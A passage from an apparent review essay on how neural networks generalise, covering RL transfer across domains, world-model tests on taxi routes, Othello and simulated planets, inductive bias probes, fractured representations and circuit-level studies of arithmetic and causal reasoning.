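Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning helps with some tasks and hurts others. They treat answering as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In a simplified mathematical model, training keeps the strategies that the maths problems most favour, in their old proportions, and drops the rest. If a strategy that works is called valid, and execution is perfect, the chance of success on a new task becomes

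P(after) = P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities on the right describe the model before training.

Suppose a model uses strategy A on 50% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 20%, and maths training favours A and B. The model then stops using C, and B's share rises to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. The success rate on a task that only B can solve rises from 30% to 37.5%, while the rate on a task that only C can solve falls from 20% to zero.

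The researchers found some support for this by having Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each before training and 16 times each after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later responses used a strategy absent from all earlier responses to the same question, but 16 attempts could easily miss a strategy that the original model rarely used.

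Transfer also depends on direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training in any of four domains improved maths, whereas logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model was trained on them directly. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, which raised the share of hard maths problems it could solve from 16% to 36%. In the other direction, *WildSci* (2026) found that maths training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model at maths but not at science.

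Models may improve easily at maths because their training already included so much of it. They may have learned the necessary steps and need only a better way to choose among them. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compared two models that were trained on artificial tasks and then tested on maths. The model with more varied training was better at finding the structure of a problem and did better on most of the harder tests. The other was better at carrying out long calculations and scored higher on MATH500. The paper concludes that a preference for good strategies can transfer, but carrying them out still requires training in the subject itself.

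## Retraining on new questions about a known world

Researchers who teach a model an invented fact control what it reads about that fact, but they still have to decide what the fact implies. For example, if a model is taught that Prince has a new brother, it is debatable whether the brother must share Prince's mother. Simulated worlds avoid this problem because researchers write the rules themselves or borrow those of a board game. They can then calculate the true state φ(x) after any history x and check whether a model's answers depend on it. They also know exactly what the model has seen. In most of this work, they train a network from scratch only on sequences from one such world.

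A *world model* is a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state, where the state determines the correct answers. For a taxi driver deciding where to turn, the state could be the current intersection and the destination, since the route so far doesn't affect which turns are correct.

### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and the transformers learned to predict the next direction.

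The tests use the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. In the most compact description of such a system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A model that has recovered the street map must therefore do two things:

- *compression*: after two routes that reach the same state, it must allow the same continuations;
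- *distinction*: after two routes that reach different states, it must allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other, and the real map must agree.

These are forms of invariance and sensitivity. Checking only the next move can mislead because the continuations may need to be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which players play until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

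The researchers built three training sets: one of shortest routes, one of shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one of random walks. Distinction *recall* is the share of real differences between two states that the model captures, and distinction *precision* is the share of the model's differences that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
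|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest** | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| **Shortest, with traffic** | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| **Random walks** | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe recovered the taxi's location from the random-walk model 99% of the time, but the model failed the compression test for half the states. So the model encoded the location, but its predictions did not always depend on it alone.

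The compression test is strict, however. For each pair of routes, the researchers generated 30 continuations after the first route and checked that the model gave every turn a probability above 1% after the second. A pair would fail if a single turn slipped from 1.1% to 0.9%. If the continuations averaged 20 turns, each pair would face 600 checks, and a 0.1% chance of failure on each check would fail about 45% of pairs. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from a model that treats the two routes in each pair almost identically.

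Two other results suggest that the strict threshold doesn't fully explain the problem. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes and found impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. They then built a map from correct routes after corrupting as many of them as the model got wrong. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just scattered wrong turns.

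They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% of the time with three quarters replaced. It had seen many wandering routes in training, while the shortest-route model had seen none. For most practical purposes, the random-walk model's map was usable despite its low compression score.

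Longer training helps too, so some of the original incoherence was probably due to undertraining. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that performance had not settled after one pass through the random walks. After six passes, an ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and handled 85% of routes with the heaviest detours. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95%.

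Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8×8 board. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. Evidently, ordinary next-move prediction on the right data can produce a network that passes.

### Random labels on a short line

All of these tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and a slightly different team examine how a network learns a new task. They call their method an *inductive bias probe*, but unlike the probes discussed so far, it does not read the network's internal activity. An *inductive bias* is the kind of pattern a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data. A learner with the right world model should tend to adopt patterns that depend only on the state.

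The procedure for worlds with a finite number of states is:

1. Flip a coin for each state to label it 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 sequences with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin flips, 100 times in all, and count how often each pair of sequences gets the same prediction.

Coin flips set the labels, so only the state connects them. The method does not score accuracy, because a dataset may leave some states unlabelled, and either guess is acceptable for those states.

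Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where the probabilities are over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network *respects* state by treating equivalent inputs alike. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* between states.

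In a simple example, a counter starts at the left end of a line with three positions and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay. The sequences "R, L" and "stay" both leave it at the start, while "R" leaves it in the middle. The table compares two imaginary learners, one that tracks the position and one that counts moves to the right but ignores moves to the left. Each cell gives the learner's predictions for "R, L", "stay" and "R", in that order.

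| Labels of the start and the middle | Tracks the position | Ignores moves to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first learner always gives "R, L" and "stay" the same prediction, so its R-IB is 1. The second does so in two of the four rows, so its R-IB is 0.5. D-IB compares "R, L" with "R" and "stay" with "R". The first learner gives each pair different predictions in two of the four rows, so its D-IB is 0.5. The second gives "stay" and "R" different predictions in two rows but never does so for "R, L" and "R", so its D-IB is 0.25.

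A perfect learner gets a D-IB of only 0.5 because the coin flips for two different states match half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect for both measures. As with invariance and sensitivity, neither score means much alone. A learner that guesses at random also gets a perfect D-IB, since its guesses differ half the time.

On a line with five positions, every pretrained network made only legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.483 for R-IB and 0.677 for D-IB. The best network, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time), scored 0.782 and 0.921. Scores were high on very short lines and fell as the line got longer. One likely reason is that on a line of three, the legal moves reveal the position, because the counter can't move left from the start or right from the end. On a line of five, the three inner positions all allow the same moves,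 so training on next-move prediction does less to make the network distinguish them.

### Planets without Newton

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, encoded the bodies' positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on them. The model predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

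Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force between two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the transformer had got as far as Newton, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict this force. They first gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

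They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of systems, the program returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance. The same program found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a simple method that took the true masses, positions and velocities as input and looked up the most similar known states.

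These strange formulas show that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law closely enough for the search program to find it. They are not necessarily laws that the transformer uses, because the program returns a formula for any set of predictions, including noisy ones.

The comparison method also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A planet's orbit depends on its star's mass but hardly at all on the planet's, so the orbit gives almost no information about the planet's mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data, enough to work out the constant Gm₁m₂ for that system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula search still failed to recover the law.

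A broader test used 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

### Othello and legal moves

For Othello, the researchers compared five types of pretrained network with copies that started from random weights. The RNN, like the LSTM, is an older design, while Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer ones that carry a running summary of the sequence. The table shows each score without and with pretraining. The last column gives accuracy on a more natural task, identifying whether black or white has more tiles on the board.

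| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on who has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RNN** | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| **LSTM** | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| **Transformer** | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| **Mamba** | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| **Mamba-2** | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Training the transformer to make legal Othello moves did not improve its R-IB and considerably lowered its D-IB. Taken at face value, these results mean that its inductive bias was worse after training on 20 million games than with random weights.

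The paper suggests that the networks group together different boards that have the same legal next moves, since knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next one. Among pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, and all five networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to predict the board itself, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it predicted still had the correct set of legal moves.

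This is decent evidence, but boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways too. On the line with five positions, for example, the three inner positions share their legal moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A network that treated nearby positions alike would produce the same pattern without grouping positions by legal moves.

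Ordinary training also gives a network some incentive to represent more than the next move requires, because what it computes now can help it predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello transformer with a "myopic" one trained without that incentive. The myopic network represented much less of the board, but it also learned the game less well, which could explain part of the difference.

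### The sign of a correlation

Tests of inductive bias matter more if they predict how well a network will learn useful tasks, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that they do. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on three questions: who has more tiles, whether black has more tiles in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. They reported that the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which combines the two scores, correlated with accuracy on the three tasks at 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960.

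The paper describes these correlations as "unsigned", which gives their strength but not their direction. Recalculating them from the published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks that scored better on the probe tended to do worse on the new tasks, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

The untrained RNN strongly affects these figures. Its D-IB is 0.990, which gives it a ratio of 22.8, while no other network's ratio exceeds 5. Its low R-IB suggests that its predictions were close to random, and random predictions produce a high D-IB. Without it, the correlation for the edge task is still about −0.43 across the other nine networks, so the claim remains unsupported.

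The accuracy column in the table supports the same conclusion. Pretraining improved accuracy for all five networks. The transformer gained 20 percentage points, even though its probe scores stayed the same or got worse, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board that R-IB and D-IB did not detect.

Random labels may be the reason. A coin flip often gives two nearly identical boards opposite labels, so a network needs to treat them as unrelated to get a high D-IB. Natural questions rarely have opposite answers on such similar boards. For example, if black has more tiles on one board, it probably also has more on a board that differs by one tile. A network that treats similar boards alike will therefore do well on this question, even though it does poorly on random labels.

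The Othello probe also covered only a small, early part of the game. The researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all lead to a single board, so that networks could not pass just by recognizing that two sequences contain the same moves. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.862 for R-IB and 0.363 for D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853. It gave nearly uniform answers when it had little data and more varied ones when it had a lot, so the figures for 100 examples are one point on a trade-off between R-IB and D-IB.

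The definition of the probe is still sound. If equivalent histories get different predictions after fine-tuning, the learner isn't using the state alone. But the Othello results don't support the further claim that high scores lead to better transfer.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replies directly to the planet experiment and attributes the failure to three choices in the network's design and training.

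The first concerns how the original researchers represented positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens don't indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so a transformer has to learn the geometry of space from the data. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the original network's token representations, the R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances, which it would need to calculate forces.

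In experiments with simple waves, they found that the quality of this map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helps, and so does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

The second problem occurs when positions are given as ordinary numbers. The network predicts each new position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up. In some runs, the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the network to handle such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

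Newton's force still did not appear clearly. The third change was to limit the network's input to the last two positions instead of 100. A linear probe could then read the force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, up from about 0.9. With 100 positions, the probe could instead read the shape and orientation of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

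The success with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that receives only r(t) and r(t − Δt) can't predict the next position accurately unless it works out a, or something equivalent. The researchers left it almost nothing else to learn. They also used a simpler world in which every star has the same pull, so the force depends only on the planet's position.

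The results show that a transformer can represent force when the way space is encoded and the length of its memory favour it, so the earlier failure was not inevitable. They also confirm the original paper's main point that excellent predictions don't guarantee a Newtonian representation, since the network that predicted best relied on ellipses.

Whether the Keplerian network lacks a world model depends on what counts as one. If every star has the same pull, a planet's position and velocity are determined by the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and its place on it. The Keplerian network could therefore represent the same state as Newton's variables do, using different variables. The coin-flip version of the probe would treat the two descriptions as equivalent, because it depends only on whether two states are equal. The planet version uses labels that are linear in Newton's variables,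 which puts a network that tracks ellipses at a disadvantage.

Liu and colleagues used probes to show that force is present in the Newtonian network. They did not fine-tune their networks on new questions, so their results don't show whether the Newtonian network would use force to learn something else.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Fine-tuning may be part of the problem. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the planet experiment and compared two ways of getting the force out of the transformer. When they used a linear probe on the unchanged network, its predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, even in systems outside the range of the training data. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05.

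Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erased knowledge the network had. They found that it weakened the internal signals for speed and distance but not for mass, and they attribute the loss to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the formula search, for which *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

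The linear probe was also off by 24.5% on average, so the unchanged network had only a rough version of the force, though that is still more than the fine-tuning results suggested. This fits with Liu and colleagues' finding of a poor map in the token representations, because the force was easiest to read in the network's ninth block, after much more processing.

A linear probe shows whether information is present in the network, while fine-tuning shows whether the network builds on that information when it learns. A representation that disappears after a few thousand training steps is of little use for fine-tuning the network on a new task, so the original failure still matters. But the network failed to keep and use its representation of the force, which is different from never having had one. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' language models stored facts but failed to retrieve them for two-step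 questions.

Changes to pretraining can make the knowledge more durable. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) still trained the model to predict tokens, but they gave positions relative to the star and added a training signal for how the network's internal state should change as the planet moves. They then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. A score of 1 means that predicted forces point in exactly the right direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles to it. The average score rose from 0.337 for a plain transformer to 0.544, equivalent to reducing a constant error from about 70° to 57°. The predictions improved but were still poor, and the result comes from a single pretraining run.

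### How far this extends to large language models

We can't assume that the failure rates of small networks trained only on coordinates apply to large language models, because the training text of large models includes many statements of Newton's law, along with worked examples.

An appendix to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. The researchers couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and gave the strength of the force at ten of them under the neutral heading "Outcome". The model had to predict the strength at the rest. Most of the predictions for the five solar systems were poor.

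The task is fair because the pattern can be found from the prompt. In the printed example, two of the labelled points have a squared distance of about 728 and an outcome of about 0.0000291, so the product is about 0.0212. Under an inverse-square law this product is constant, so the outcome at the last point, where the squared distance is 657, should be about 0.0000323. A model that recognized the law could have filled in every value with simple arithmetic.

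But it would have had to do that arithmetic hundreds of times, and the appendix doesn't separate failing to recognize the law from failing to carry it out. Asking the models what the outcomes represented, or letting them write code, would have helped distinguish the two. The researchers also did not calculate R-IB, D-IB or anything similar for these models, because running the full probe would have been too expensive. The appendix therefore shows that three older models often missed a physical law when nobody mentioned it, but doesn't measure their inductive bias.

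Replacing fine-tuning with prompting may also change the result. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages. Their inductive biases were similar, but often became less similar as the number of examples grew. The difference may not matter much with only ten labels per prompt.

The Myhill-Nerode tests are easier to apply to language models. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats and each statement rules out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time. The best score on this compression test in the published table is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although Vafa and colleagues write in the text that no model exceeded 40%.

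The scoring is strict here too. A model failed if its judgments after the two sets of statements differed on any of five possible next statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would score 0.21. GPT-4's failures on puzzles with several solutions may therefore be due to ordinary errors rather than to different representations of the two sets of statements. Repeating each question would distinguish between these explanations.

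Mehri and Schütze's experiment with animal emblems comes closer to a full inductive bias probe for language models, with continents as the states and animals as the arbitrary labels. Its results varied so much between relations that a language model may have the right inductive bias for one part of what it knows but not another. A test on planets or board games therefore can't show whether a model has the right bias across everything it knows.

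## What the failures show about the model's internals

GPT-3 totalled the stationery correctly and the birds incorrectly, so it can't have applied one reliable adding procedure to both. At least three internal failures could explain this, and the answers don't show which occurred. The model may never form a record of the quantities (3, 2, 4) when the objects are birds. It may form the record but read it out differently in the later steps that produce an answer. Or it may have one adding procedure for stationery and a separate, worse one for birds.

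Researchers can look inside a model to find out which explanation is right. They can train a probe and use it to test for the quantities, or disable part of the network and see which answers get worse. They can also copy internal activity from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another, a technique called *activation patching*.

| Explanation | Probe for the quantities in the bird question | Disabling the parts that add stationery | What should help with birds |
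|---|---|---|---|
| **Absent information** | Finds nothing | No clear prediction | Supplying the missing information |
| **Different read-out** | Finds them | Probably affects birds too | A reminder, or a small change to the later steps |
| **Separate mechanisms** | May find them | Leaves birds unaffected | Practice with birds |

A real failure can have more than one of these causes. For example, a model might have a separate procedure for birds that also fails to track one of the quantities.

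### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues develop the idea of separate mechanisms in their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*. A representation is fractured if the information behind one concept, such as how to add, is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce both faults. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with one piece for each ability and no interference between the pieces.

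Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked their favourites from 15 pictures and a program randomly changed the networks behind those favourites. They converted the skull network to a standard layered design and made a copy with random weights. They then trained the copy by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, until it drew a practically identical skull.

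Each neuron also has a value for every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stays intact. In the trained network, the changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they say these are broadly representative, and they published the full set. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network only swings the stem from side to side.

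The picture shows a network's output for every input it can receive, so nobody could distinguish the two skull networks by testing their outputs. Perfect behaviour therefore doesn't establish that a model has unified internals. The difference appears only when somebody changes the weights, as further training also does. Kumar and colleagues infer that a fractured network will be worse at learning new things, but changing single weights tests this only indirectly. Retraining both networks to draw a different skull would be a more direct test.

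### Is the skull a fair comparison?

A network can store a feature in a combination of neurons instead of a single one. The trained network might therefore look disorderly only because the researchers examined it one neuron at a time and so used the wrong basis, or set of axes.

Kumar and colleagues reply with two further checks. They first redrew the trained network's activity along the combinations of neurons that vary most. This looked slightly more orderly, but far less so than the Picbreeder network. They then changed groups of weights in random directions, which is a better check because rotating the axes leaves a random direction just as random. If the trained network were only a rotated version of the Picbreeder one, these changes should have affected both similarly. Instead, the effects were orderly in the Picbreeder network and disorderly in the trained one. This rules out a simple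 rotation, but the trained network could still be organised in some more complicated way.

The comparison with language models is harder to defend. The trained network is fitted to every pixel, so it never has to generalise, and nothing in training favours using one part twice. A language model encounters addition in many contexts and must predict sentences it has never seen, which puts some pressure on it to reuse a procedure. The Picbreeder network also had an unusual history, in which visitors selected a symmetric ancestor long before anything looked like a skull.

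Gradient descent may not be the main cause of fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's own evolutionary method produced much more bloated networks when it was aimed at a fixed picture without human guidance. They call their analogy imperfect and acknowledge that more data might unify a language model's procedures, but they expect fracture to persist on subjects with little data.

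### Signs of fracture in language models

The counting example is the paper's first evidence from a language model. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, so Kumar and colleagues looked for newer examples and found two in GPT-4o in spring 2025.

In the first, GPT-4o had to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a sequence. It succeeded in all three tries with numbers and failed in all three with the words "I am coming for tomorrow that way". But in two of the failures, it replaced the right four words, and its only mistake was to change "am" to "are" after replacing "I" with "You" or "We". It seems to have applied the same procedure to words and then corrected the grammar. That could be entanglement, but it isn't good evidence of fracture.

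The second example fits the hypothesis better. GPT-4o could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but it failed each time with an ape. It evidently had some procedure for adding a thumb and didn't apply it to the ape. But the training data probably contain far fewer pictures of apes' hands, so GPT-4o might have had trouble drawing them in general.

A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), finds the most striking evidence of fracture in older or smaller models. It also cites simple, regular patterns of activity in language models as a sign that the models represent some topics well. It calls for better measures of fracture, so this work is not yet a settled, direct test.

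Ordinary training doesn't always produce entanglement. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by several processes at once. A network could represent every combination of the processes' states or track each process separately. In one experiment the first option takes 242 dimensions and the second takes 10, as expected for five processes with three states each (3⁵ − 1 and 5 × 2). The paper found that the transformers tended to track the processes separately. This is evidence against entanglement in simple worlds, but it doesn't show whether a language model would use one procedure in different contexts.

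### Collections of heuristics

Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of how trained networks carry out particular tasks. In one, a network that had learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves used many local rules rather than one general rule for flipping tiles. For example, if somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to one player. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that language models similarly do arithmetic with many rules that each apply only to a certain range of numbers. When Claude added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. That rule can't produce 95 by itself, so another part of the model must have supplied the exact digits.

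A collection of heuristics can be coherent, because coherent representation depends on whether a model uses the same rules in each setting. A hundred narrow rules could form a single procedure that the model uses for pencils, chickens and bare numbers.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested this with sums written in symbols, in computer code and as word problems. The neurons that mattered most for one format tended to matter for the others too, while less important neurons were more specific to one format. These models therefore do arithmetic with a patchwork of heuristics, much of which is shared across formats.

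A *circuit* is a set of components inside a model that is sufficient to perform a task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) locates a reference circuit separately and uses it to predict whether a model will solve individual problems in another format. The paper also describes earlier work by Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that a single circuit handles both digits and Spanish number words.

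But Howe and Wingate (2026) report in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that models can keep different versions of one concept separate, such as the same facts in English and Swahili or the same function in two programming languages.

### Different circuits for the same task

The most direct way to test whether a model uses separate mechanisms for variants of a task is to find the circuit for one variant and see whether it works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this with 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive sentences, from four tasks in three models. The circuit for one variant often failed on the other, and in some pairs this happened in both directions.

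This is good evidence for separate mechanisms, but the circuits were small, and a search may leave out a component that only the second variant needs. The paper also reports that the circuits had different components, which is weaker evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found several circuits that could each perform the same task but had almost no components in common. A search may therefore also find different circuits for two variants that the model handles in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this "phantom specialization" and reports it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

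Redundancy also makes it harder to interpret experiments that disable components. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes pairs of circuits in which one contributes more when researchers disable the other. A model that still performs well after a circuit is disabled may therefore have been relying on that circuit beforehand. If two duplicate circuits always produce the same answer, the model's behaviour is coherent even though its internals are fractured. The risk is that a later change will affect only one of them.

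### Replacing names with placeholders

Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, examines whether a failed transfer comes from absent information or a different read-out. The paper uses causal questions like those in CLadder, the benchmark mentioned earlier. In one example, the chance that a husband sets the alarm is 77%. The chance that it rings is 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. The overall chance that it rings is therefore

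0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 64.5%,

and the answer to "Is ringing alarm less likely than silent alarm overall?" is no. A second version replaces "husband" with X₂ and "alarm" with X₃, and keeps the numbers. The *lexical gap* is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the versions with placeholders.

Yu trained each model on both versions of 1,500 CLadder questions, with an added penalty when the model's answers to the two versions differed. The training adjusted only a small set of extra weights. The table shows the gap before and after training, in percentage points, on 200 new CLadder questions and on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks not used in training.

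| Model | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 8.0 → −2.5 | 34.0 → 24.8 | 23.0 → 18.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 3.5 → 0.5 | 27.0 → 19.7 | 21.5 → 21.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | −2.0 → 0.5 | 27.5 → 22.5 | 19.5 → 22.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 2.5 → −0.3 | 40.5 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 17.8 |
| **Mistral-7B (gentler training)** | 4.5 → 0.5 | 38.0 → 37.0 | 23.5 → 20.5 |
| **Phi-3-mini** | 4.5 → 0.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 | 20.5 → 18.5 |

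The gap on CLadder was very small before training and almost disappeared afterward. Yu notes that on larger samples the untrained models' gaps are not clearly different from zero. These models also scored close to chance on the yes-or-no questions. Llama got 54.0% right with names and 51.5% with placeholders before training, and about 95% on both afterward, so the training mainly taught it to answer CLadder questions.

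CRASS and e-CARE have large gaps, most of which remained. Some of this is probably reasonable, because these benchmarks rely more on everyday knowledge. If a question asks what would have happened had somebody touched a fire, replacing "fire" with X₁ hides the fact that it burns. In such cases the placeholder removes something relevant from the state φ, and equal performance on both versions would be suspicious.

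The account also fails for some models. Phi-3's gap on CLadder closed mostly because the model got worse at the original questions. Gemma-2-2B improved on both versions, but its internal signals for the answer moved further apart. Qwen2.5-3B showed the expected internal changes, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. Mistral lost other abilities under the standard training, and gentler training barely changed its gap on CRASS. Qwen-14B remained sensitive to the choice of placeholder, such as VAR_A instead of X₁.

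In one of Yu's comparison runs, training Qwen-7B only on questions with real names raised its accuracy on those questions from 62.5% to 85.0% and on questions with placeholders from 54.5% to 75.5%. Nearly all of the improvement transferred, although the paper presents the result as a 1.5-point widening of the accuracy gap. This transfer would be surprising if Qwen had separate mechanisms for the two versions.

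### What Vernier's probe and patching show

Yu argues that the placeholder versions still produce the relevant information inside the model, but that the model reads it out differently. One piece of evidence is a probe that Yu trained on the original questions to identify which of 12 families of variable names a question uses. On the placeholder versions, the probe for Qwen-7B was right 48.0% of the time before the model's extra training and 69.5% after.

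This rules out the idea that training closed the gap by erasing the story from the model's activity. But the probe can't settle the main question, because it only detects whether the story is about alarms, and the correct answer doesn't depend on that. The model's activity could identify the story perfectly and contain no information about the probabilities. A better probe would test whether the correct answer can be read from the model's activity on the placeholder version before any extra training.

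Yu also used activation patching. About four fifths of the way through the network, Yu copied the activity at the last position, where the model produces its answer, from the original question into the placeholder version. The untrained Qwen-7B then gave the same answer to the placeholder version as to the original 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the activity came from an unrelated question. Copying from the original also raised accuracy on the placeholder version from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the original's 61.5%.

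The patch shows that activity at this point largely determines the answer. But the copied activity comes from a question that had the real names, so the patch would work even if the information was absent from the placeholder version. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of two-step facts by copying activity only within a single question.

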